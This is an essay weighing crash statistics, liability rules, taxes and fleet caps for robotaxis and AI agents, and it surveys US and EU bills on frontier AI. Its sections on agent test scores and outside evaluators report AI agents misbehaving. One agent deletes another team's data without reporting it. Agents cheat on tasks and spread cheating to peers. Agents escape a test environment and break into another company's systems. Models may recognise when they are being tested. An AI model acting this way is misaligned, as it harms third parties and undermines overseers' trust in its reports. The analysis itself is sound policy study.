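Waymo compiled the comparison itself. Peer-reviewed journals have published the method, and anyone can download the mileage and match each crash to the report the company had to file with NHTSA. The human rates come from police records of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crowded districts are more dangerous.

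Many crashes involving human drivers are never reported to police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury crash rate, assuming that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, a national estimate that may not fit every city. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look a little safer than they are.

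Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. The method has several gaps. The comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car may have contributed, because police records also leave out such vehicles. It does not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. It does not cover snow or motorways, where Waymo has driven little. It also does not measure delays, so a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance counts as harmless unless there is a collision.

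Some of Waymo's cars also travel empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury. This can't explain most of the difference, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injuries did.

A harder test would compare Waymo with sober, attentive people in new cars, since the average for human drivers includes drunk drivers. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for unimpaired drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Researchers can at least use insurance records to test the effect of newer cars.

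### Insurance claims

The Swiss Re study counted liability claims, which people make when they think the other side should pay, so its counts are a rough measure of the crashes a company caused. Waymo's own comparison also includes crashes that were entirely somebody else's fault. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage than human drivers and 92 percent fewer for injuries. The human figures came from more than 500,000 claims and over 200 billion miles of driving.

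Human Progress, quoting Waymo's announcement, reports that Waymo had nine property damage claims, where human drivers would have had 78, and two injury claims, where they would have had 26. With so few injury claims, the true reduction in them could be anywhere from about 72 to 99 percent. Both injury claims were still open, so their cost was unknown.

*Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest generation human driven vehicles* also compares Waymo with cars built between 2018 and 2021, many of which can brake automatically or warn the driver. Waymo's advantage over these cars was only slightly smaller, at 86 percent for property damage and 90 percent for injuries.

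Swiss Re did the study together with Waymo, and three people who wrote an earlier Swiss Re paper on 3.8 million miles also wrote Waymo's own crash studies. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to get such figures right. Even so, a regulator should treat the insurance claims as a second kind of evidence and not as a fully independent check.

Claims understate harm if victims do not pursue them. Waymo has had about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles but only about 0.08 injury claims, or roughly one claim for every eight crashes. Most of the gap may come from crashes that other drivers caused. Some could come from people with minor injuries who decided a claim was not worth the trouble, which is the problem Shavell worried about.

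### Tesla and the Chinese fleets

All operators of driverless cars in the United States must report their crashes to NHTSA, but calculating a crash rate also requires mileage. Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage for each area. David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, has said he hopes other companies will do the same.

Tesla's Cybercab entered service only in September 2026, and a small fleet accumulates safety evidence slowly. Fifty cars driving 50,000 miles a year each would cover 2.5 million miles a year. Human drivers would have about eight injury crashes over that distance, according to Waymo's benchmark for Austin, so one year would be enough to reveal a large difference in either direction. Showing that the cars cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers would take seven years without a serious injury, and showing the same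 for deaths would take 110 years without a death. Waymo's good record cannot substitute for this evidence, because Tesla's cars run different software.

NHTSA's reporting order does not cover driverless taxis in China. Regulators there would need each company's crash counts and mileage, along with a local benchmark for human drivers. American drivers' injury rates would be a poor substitute because they differ more than threefold between San Francisco and Phoenix.

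### An estimated charge per mile

A corrective tax on Waymo would depend on how much harm its cars do, so most disputes about human benchmarks don't affect it. For a first estimate, it is enough to know the rates of serious crashes, other injury crashes and property damage claims, and to assign a dollar value to each. The values in the table are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works, and the middle column is not a recommended tax.

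| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal crashes per million miles | 0.0023 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| Cost of each | $1 million | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| Other injury crashes per million miles | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Cost of each | $20,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Property damage claims per million miles | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Cost of each | $5,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| **Charge per mile** | **0.5 cents** | **6.4 cents** | **25 cents** |

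The middle column uses the crash and claim rates observed so far. The high column uses the top of the 95 percent range for each rate. The low column uses the bottom, except that for other injuries it counts only crashes that led to a claim. The highest charge is about fifty times the lowest. The assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the true figure is probably well inside this range, but a company and a safety campaigner could still defend figures that differ by a factor of several.

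Serious crashes account for 2.8 of the 6.4 cents in the middle column, and that 2.8 cents is based on only three crashes. A fourth would have raised the charge by almost a cent. For the Tesla fleet of 50 cars, a single serious crash in a year would imply a charge of a dollar a mile for that harm alone, and a year without one would imply no charge for it. The state could avoid such jumps by charging small companies the industry's average rate, but they would then save hardly any tax by making their own cars safer.

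Several things are missing from the estimate or count too heavily in it:

- NHTSA's reports give only the worst injury in each crash, so a crash that hurts four people counts the same as one that hurts one.
- The injury figures include Waymo's own passengers, who chose to ride. A tax for harm to outsiders should leave them out.
- In crashes with another car, the charge covers the whole loss even if the other driver was careless. Shavell would accept that for a tax on mileage.
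- The crash record can't show the risk of a fault that strikes the whole fleet. A 1 percent chance each year of $1 billion in damage, spread over 200 million miles a year, would add 5 cents a mile, and a few quiet years would neither confirm nor rule it out.

With the middle dollar values, an average human driver does about 74 cents of harm per mile in the same places. If a state charged robotaxis 6 cents per mile and human drivers much less than 74, some passengers would switch back to human-driven cars, which are more dangerous. Talley found the same problem with applying strict liability only to driverless cars. A charge on robotaxis therefore makes most sense as part of a charge on all driving, with a far lower rate for fleets with safety records like Waymo's.

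### What test scores for AI agents measure

AI agents perform tasks far more often than cars kill people, so data on them accumulate quickly. By the same formula, a company whose agent completes 30 million tasks without a serious failure can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 10 million. A popular agent might complete that many tasks in weeks. The main difficulty is that the calculation assumes that somebody would notice each failure and that failures are independent. A firm may not find out for months that an agent has altered the firm's records, and copies of one agent share their flaws.

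Public evidence comes mostly from tests. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on 17 sets of safety tests. One set measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to make a task look finished or successful. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios secret so developers cannot train models on them.

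*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Gray Swan gives Gemini 4 Neon, a newer Google model, a score of 8.0 percent.

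These are large differences, and a customer choosing an agent should pay attention to them. They don't amount to expected harm. The expected harm from one task is

*Σ f(s) p(s) h(s),*

where *f(s)* is how often situation *s* comes up in real work, *p(s)* is the chance that the agent misbehaves in it, and *h(s)* is the resulting harm to outsiders. Gray Swan's test estimates *p* for 25 situations and gives them all equal weight. It provides no figure for *f* or *h*.

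Suppose one real task in 1,000 tempts an agent to cheat. One agent cheats on 1 percent of these tasks by deleting outsiders' data, which costs them $10,000 each time. Another cheats on 8 percent of them, but only by exaggerating its results, which costs outsiders $100 each time. The expected harm per task is 10 cents for the first agent and 0.8 cents for the second. If a safety test scores agents by how often they cheat when tempted, a tax proportional to the scores would charge the second agent's company more, even though its agent does less harm.

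The scores may still carry some information about serious harm. Cawley (2026) takes its headline from a quotation to that effect, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами...* (2026) reports Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. It also reports that in July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a test. This reward hacking harmed another company, but no customer was using the agents, so neither a tax on customers' tasks nor a cap on users would have prevented it.

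An agent's tendency to cheat also depends heavily on its surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A regulator who set one tax rate per model would ignore how customers arrange the agents, which can change the rate of cheating more than twentyfold.

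Testers can also miss cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, searched old test records for cheating and warned that its figures include only what its tool detected, so some cases may be missing. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable. It instead plants opportunities to cheat that a program can recognise automatically. This works well for the planted cheats but can't count those nobody thought of.

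User reports cover a few of the problems that tests miss. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 public complaints about agents. An AI model sorted them by type and severity, rating 41 percent as harmless and 3.4 percent, or 121 cases, as irreversible or critical. Only 6 percent involved reward hacking, while 17 percent involved destructive actions, so a test for reward hacking alone would miss much of what bothers users. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a small annoyance. A regulator also cannot calculate a rate of severe failures from the 121 cases without knowing how many tasks the agents performed.

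A regulator can learn little about the risk of a catastrophe from tests or complaints. Showing from experience alone that the yearly risk is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without a disaster. The regulator therefore has to estimate the risk by reasoning about what a model can do, how it behaves under pressure, and how well its developer contains it. The companies hold most of the evidence on these questions.

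### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Outside testers used to see mainly the finished model, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that this is too late because the developer may already be using the model internally. It also argues that the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, and that a model may recognise when somebody is testing it. Tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

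In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started work with access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who have company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions. Anthropic says it cannot make everything public because some information would help criminals or is commercially sensitive.

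METR's first report under this arrangement shows how much redactions can matter. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which affects how quickly new dangers may appear. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work lasted more than eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. It allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

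Earlier in the year, METR had studied the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Companies that show evaluators more may well hold back more from the public, but the contrast between the two reports doesn't prove this, because they covered different subjects.

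In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports that OpenAI is also expanding its work with outside evaluators, and that there are doubts about the science of testing and the evaluators' independence.

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in, or depend on, the company they evaluate. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. But the developers still choose which evaluators to admit. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

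A regulator deciding whether to allow a release could make some use of METR's conclusions without seeing the evidence behind them, much as investors rely on an auditor's opinion. But to set a tax, the state would have to convert the findings into dollars per task or per year and defend that figure against a company that knows what the redacted passages contain. It could do so only if its own officials had the right to read those passages.

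## Laws and cases in which the instruments have been used

No government appears to charge a robotaxi company or an AI developer a tax equal to the expected harm of its systems. Current laws instead combine permits, ceilings and liability. In California, for example, a company that wants to run driverless cars needs a permit, must show that it can pay $5 million in damages and must report its crashes. People injured by its cars can also sue it.

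### The American cap on exempted cars

A manufacturer whose vehicle does not meet a federal safety standard, perhaps because it has no brake pedal, can ask the US Department of Transportation for a temporary exemption. The manufacturer usually has to show that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. Under most of these exemptions, the manufacturer may sell no more than 2,500 such vehicles in the country in any 12 months, according to OpenJurist's *49 USC 30113*. In 2020 the delivery company Nuro became the first to get an exemption for a driverless vehicle, which covered up to 5,000 vehicles over two years.

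The cap on exempted vehicles is a poor measure of danger because it leaves out driverless cars that meet the standards. Waymo's cars have steering wheels and pedals, so they need no exemption, and the November 2026 query about school buses alone covered 2,895 of them. Tesla kept its Cybercab outside the cap by certifying that the car meets every applicable standard. The cap also applies to each manufacturer separately, at 2,500 vehicles a year, so ten manufacturers could sell 25,000 a year between them.

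A cap of 2,500 cars makes more sense as a limit on a trial. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, together they cover 125 million miles a year. Six weeks without a serious injury would then be enough to show that the cars cause serious injuries less often than human drivers do. Showing the same for deaths would take more than two years without a death.

AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* reports that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, has drafted a bill to raise the cap in one step to 90,000, 36 times the present figure. A limit based on evidence would rise in stages as each fleet established a safety record.

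Another bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, could make the cap matter less by letting manufacturers leave out manual controls. It would also require each manufacturer to write and maintain a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that its cars are safe, which officials could check. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026), the safety case would have to cover school buses, emergency vehicles and cybersecurity, among other things. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety on a draft of the bill, objected that companies could put cars into commercial service without even a minimal federal safety evaluation.

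A House subcommittee approved the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11. Debbie Dingell, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted against it (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). In June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still could not tell whether the full committee would agree on a bill, although another House committee had approved a federal framework for driverless commercial vehicles in May.

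### California and Cruise

California permits driverless cars in stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A second agency decides whether a company may charge fares. In August 2023 that agency allowed Waymo and Cruise, which General Motors controlled, to sell rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed.

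On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Halving Cruise's fleet made such an accident less likely but did not change how a car would behave in one. This matches the theory, in which a quantity limit does not affect the level of care. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to correct the software, since they all had the same fault.

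The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 22 days after the accident. It said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had at first shown it video that ended before the dragging, while Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. Either way, the DMV depended on Cruise for evidence about Cruise's own accident. Because the permits were valuable to Cruise, the threat of losing them should have encouraged honesty, but it could also have encouraged concealment.

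Press reports put Cruise's settlement with the pedestrian at between $8 million and $12 million. Cruise's parent company, General Motors, could pay that, but a small company with only the $5 million of cover that California requires could not. The state's minimum is therefore too low to compensate even one badly injured person.

General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. In 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would let it restrict a fleet's size, area or speed, or the weather it drives in, without suspending the permit. For instance, officials could keep a company's cars away from schools while it repaired their software, but let them run elsewhere.

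### Trials under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, where a company develops and tests an AI system under official supervision. If a serious risk appears and the company cannot reduce it, the authority can stop the test. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is exempt from administrative fines, but it remains liable for any harm it causes to outsiders. This arrangement fits the theory fairly well, because the company has less reason to hide problems from its supervisor and still has a reason to avoid harming anyone.

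Companies can also test certain high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, on real people outside a sandbox. An authority has to approve the plan, and the test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants normally have to give informed consent and can withdraw. The system's decisions must be reversible.

A company can get consent from job applicants because it can identify them. Getting consent for a robotaxi trial would be impossible because the company can't identify in advance everyone its cars might injure, which is also why Coase's bargains are impossible on a road. The AI Act leaves driverless cars mostly to the law on vehicle approval, where the EU used an ordinary quantity limit. Its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles at first covered only small series, which for passenger cars meant at most 1,500 of each type a year.

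### Who pays first in Europe and Britain

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a developer can owe compensation for a defective AI system even if it was not careless. The developer is also liable for defects that arise after sale through updates under its control.

Liability under the directive is less strict than Shavell's strict liability, because the victim must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A court therefore has to judge how safe the product should have been, which requires much the same knowledge as deciding a negligence case. The directive makes proof easier for victims. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the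 court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.

The directive has gaps that matter for AI agents. Only natural persons can claim, and the loss of data used for professional purposes is not covered. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim, but a company whose customer database it wipes does not. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence in some cases. Where the defence remains, developers have less reason to look for unknown dangers, which is what advocates of strict liability most want them to do.

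The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered some of these cases by helping people and companies who sued for negligence involving AI. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that the defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A company with a wiped database therefore still depends on national law, which differs between countries.

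Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay the victim if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian can therefore leave any investigation of the software to the insurer, which has the specialists and enough cases to make it worthwhile.

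Manufacturers come under pressure to make safer cars later, when insurers bring claims against them and charge owners of dangerous models higher premiums. If insurers find it too expensive to prove that software was at fault, they may spread the cost over all their customers. The insurer can refuse to cover an owner who altered the software without permission, or who did not install an update that he or she should have known was critical to safety. The Act has had little use so far because it applies only to vehicles that the government recognises as able to drive themselves. Ministers planned to bring the full approval system into force in the second half of 2027.

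### The Florida verdict against Tesla

On April 25, 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he bent to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked vehicle and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

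In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. If the compensation covers Tesla's 33 percent share, these figures imply that the jury put the whole loss at about $129 million, and that Tesla would pay nearly twice that amount in total.

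Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The case was still pending that summer, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, if the court refuses, they want punitive damages limited to three times the compensation. If the court calculated that limit from Tesla's share of the compensation, punitive damages would fall from $200 million to about $128 million, and the total to about $170 million.

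Tesla may end up paying anything from nothing to $243 million for a crash more than seven years ago. Kolstad and his co-authors worried that firms choose their level of care without knowing what a court will require, and nobody designing Autopilot in 2019 could have predicted the $243 million figure. The Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues that the verdict would require carmakers to install features that are not standard in the industry. But if courts required only features that rivals already use, liability would give no company a reason to introduce a new safety feature before its rivals.

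The punitive award is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation, and three states have already become involved in the appeal because of it. A multiple of 200, as in Weil's example, would face far more resistance.

Autopilot required the driver to watch the road, so the case offers little guidance on cars without a driver. It does show that a jury can consider the software's design even when the driver was careless.

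### Taxes that pay for compensation

Legislators usually tax a dangerous product to raise money for victims or cleanup, and rarely just to discourage accidents. They set the rate to keep a fund solvent. In exchange for paying the tax, the industry often gets protection from lawsuits.

The American tax on vaccines was originally close to a corrective tax. In 1986 Congress set up a compensation programme for vaccine injuries and financed it with a tax on each dose. The rate at first varied with the claims Congress expected from each vaccine. In 1997 Congress replaced those rates with a flat 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents.

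| Vaccine | Tax per dose before the 1997 change | Tax per dose afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough | $4.56 | $2.25 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | $4.44 | $2.25 |
| Polio | $0.29 | $0.75 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | $0.06 | $1.50 |

The tax on the last vaccine rose 25-fold although the vaccine had become no more dangerous. Since 1997 a manufacturer has not been able to reduce its tax by making a safer vaccine. It also faces few lawsuits, because injured people must first apply to the compensation programme and the law bars many claims about a vaccine's design. Safety depends mainly on the regulator that approves vaccines. The best policy in Shavell's analysis was full liability with a tax to make up the shortfall, but for vaccines the tax has largely replaced liability.

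The oil industry has paid a tax of 9 cents a barrel into a fund for oil spills. Congress let the tax lapse throughout 2019, and the extension it passed in 2020 ran to the end of 2025. The fund can pay for a cleanup to start at once and then seek repayment from the company responsible, so it helps most when nobody can identify the spiller or the spiller cannot pay. The rate is the same whether the oil travels in a safe ship or a dangerous one, as in Shavell's tanker example. The tax adds about 0.13 percent to the price of a $70 barrel, too little to reduce how much oil anyone ships. Congress separately passed a law in 1990 that phased in double hulls and made spillers liable up to a limit.

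US nuclear operators share each other's losses under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and has extended to 2065. Operators must carry $500 million of private insurance for each large reactor site. If an accident costs more, every operator pays towards the excess, up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns, in yearly instalments. With roughly 95 reactors, the insurance and these payments come to about $16 billion. The law caps the operators' liability at that total, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any further losses.

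The second layer of US nuclear accident insurance is the closest existing arrangement to Friedman's plan to make AI developers cover a rival's shortfall. Operators have never had to pay into it, because private insurance was enough for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. After that accident, the operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, as Friedman would hope. The second layer may not have been their main reason, since one company's meltdown could have led the government to close everyone's reactors. Operators also owe the same maximum for each reactor regardless of its safety record, so the second layer does not reward an operator for running a safer plant than others do.

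### Taxes on robotaxi rides

Some places tax robotaxi fares. In 2019, San Francisco voters approved a ride-hailing tax that also covers driverless cars, with a standard rate of 3.25 percent for unshared rides. Nevada adopted a 3 percent excise tax on fares in driverless vehicles in 2017. None of the robotaxi taxes adopted so far appears to vary with crash rates.

San Francisco's tax on a five-mile, $20 ride is 65 cents. At the middle estimate of 6.4 cents of harm per mile for Waymo's cars, the ride does about 32 cents of expected harm. The tax is in the right range only by coincidence, because it depends on the fare and not on crashes. Waymo would still pay 65 cents if it halved its crashes, and so would a company with ten times as many. The tax rises with demand because fares do, so it is better suited to controlling congestion than accidents.

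### Bills for frontier AI

By early December 2026, the US Congress had considered several bills on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) but passed none. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were negotiating a draft in September that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block models, and overridden state AI laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three later proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would leave stronger state laws in force, create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and let the government block dangerous models.

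The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If courts read that as liability without fault, Hugging Face could have recovered the losses caused by OpenAI's escaped agents without showing that OpenAI had been careless. Violations would carry civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

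The draft would also let the regulator require companies to state and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. This is a quantity limit on development instead of use, and the quantity is hard to define. Computing power is as unstable a measure for this limit as for a tax, and officials have no agreed unit for capability. Hashim and colleagues point out that the regulator could in effect forbid fully automated AI research by requiring human oversight, which may be easier to define. Most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months, although the government would get emergency power to halt a model almost immediately.

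The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the extreme case of a quantity limit. It would outlaw AI far beyond human abilities, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The magazine Reason argued in November that it would criminalise AI that already exists. The ban would be much harder to enforce than one on driverless cars, because finding out whether a model has a forbidden trait would require testing it.

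In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures. It would make developers strictly liable if a frontier model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. Victims could sue every developer that contributed to the model, and any one of them could owe the full amount. The institute argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory.

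Several clauses address problems that economists have found elsewhere. A developer could not use a contract to make its customers pay. A parent company that manages a developer's AI work day to day would also be liable, so it could not avoid liability by using a subsidiary with few assets, as American polluters did after *Bestfoods*. A developer that lets people download its model would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if somebody else had modified the model.

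The bill does not require developers to carry insurance or hold minimum assets. This is a serious omission because the bill applies only to harms so large that a developer may be unable to pay. Making several developers liable helps only if at least one of them can pay. The threshold for strict liability is also awkwardly abrupt. If property damage came to $950 million, victims would have to prove fault under ordinary law, but at $1.05 billion the developer would be strictly liable for all of it.

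The institute has also written a companion bill that treats frontier models as products. In Congress, Lori Trahan has drafted a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). A bill in Illinois would instead limit developers' liability. According to the synopsis of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not be liable for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Schwartzstein and Shleifer would sometimes exempt a firm from damages if it met a good safety standard. Publishing a protocol is a much weaker condition, because the protocol might be bad.

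Only the EU has powers of this kind in force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and require a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market, even if no accident has happened. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, regardless of how much harm it had caused.

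| Measure | Main instrument | When it takes effect on a model | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Standards, government testing, liability | Before use, and after harm | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Licence | Before release | Before Congress |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluation, without binding federal standards | Mainly before release | Before Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban | Before development | Before Congress |
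| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Strict liability | After a catastrophe | Model for states |
| EU AI Act | Evaluation, restriction, fines | Before or after release | In force |

### Waiting for a court or acting first

The argument for relying on courts, which is largely Weil's, is that developers who have to pay for harm will look for precautions nobody has thought of yet. The Institute for Law & AI applied this argument to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have held developers liable only if they skipped precautions listed in the law, and the institute warned policymakers not to be confident that the list was adequate.

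Regulators may also lack reliable ways to test and audit models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law and found that its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not exist yet. An official who has to approve models without a reliable test will block some safe ones and let some dangerous ones through, whereas a court rules after an accident, when it knows what went wrong.

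Those who want the government to act first reply that the public may never learn what went wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in September that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for binding standards and independent evaluations before deployment.

Courts are slow too, as the Tesla case shows, but delay alone still leaves companies a strong reason to be careful. At an interest rate of 5 percent, $243 million due in seven years is worth about $173 million today. Delay matters more if the company might go bankrupt before it has to pay, or if its system keeps hurting people in the meantime. Regulators can act faster, as California did when it took Cruise's cars off the road in three weeks.

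The Cruise case also supports the other side to some extent. The DMV had issued permits, received reports and cut the fleet, yet it found the dangerous fault only after the car had dragged someone. In practice, its power to act before an accident only let it respond quickly after one. Evaluators working inside companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, might find more faults in advance, and the government could still leave ordinary harms to the courts.

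Responding quickly after an accident is good enough for a robotaxi fleet, but not for a downloaded model, because nobody can recall it. The Future of Life Institute's five years of liability could help with such models only by making developers think harder before releasing them.
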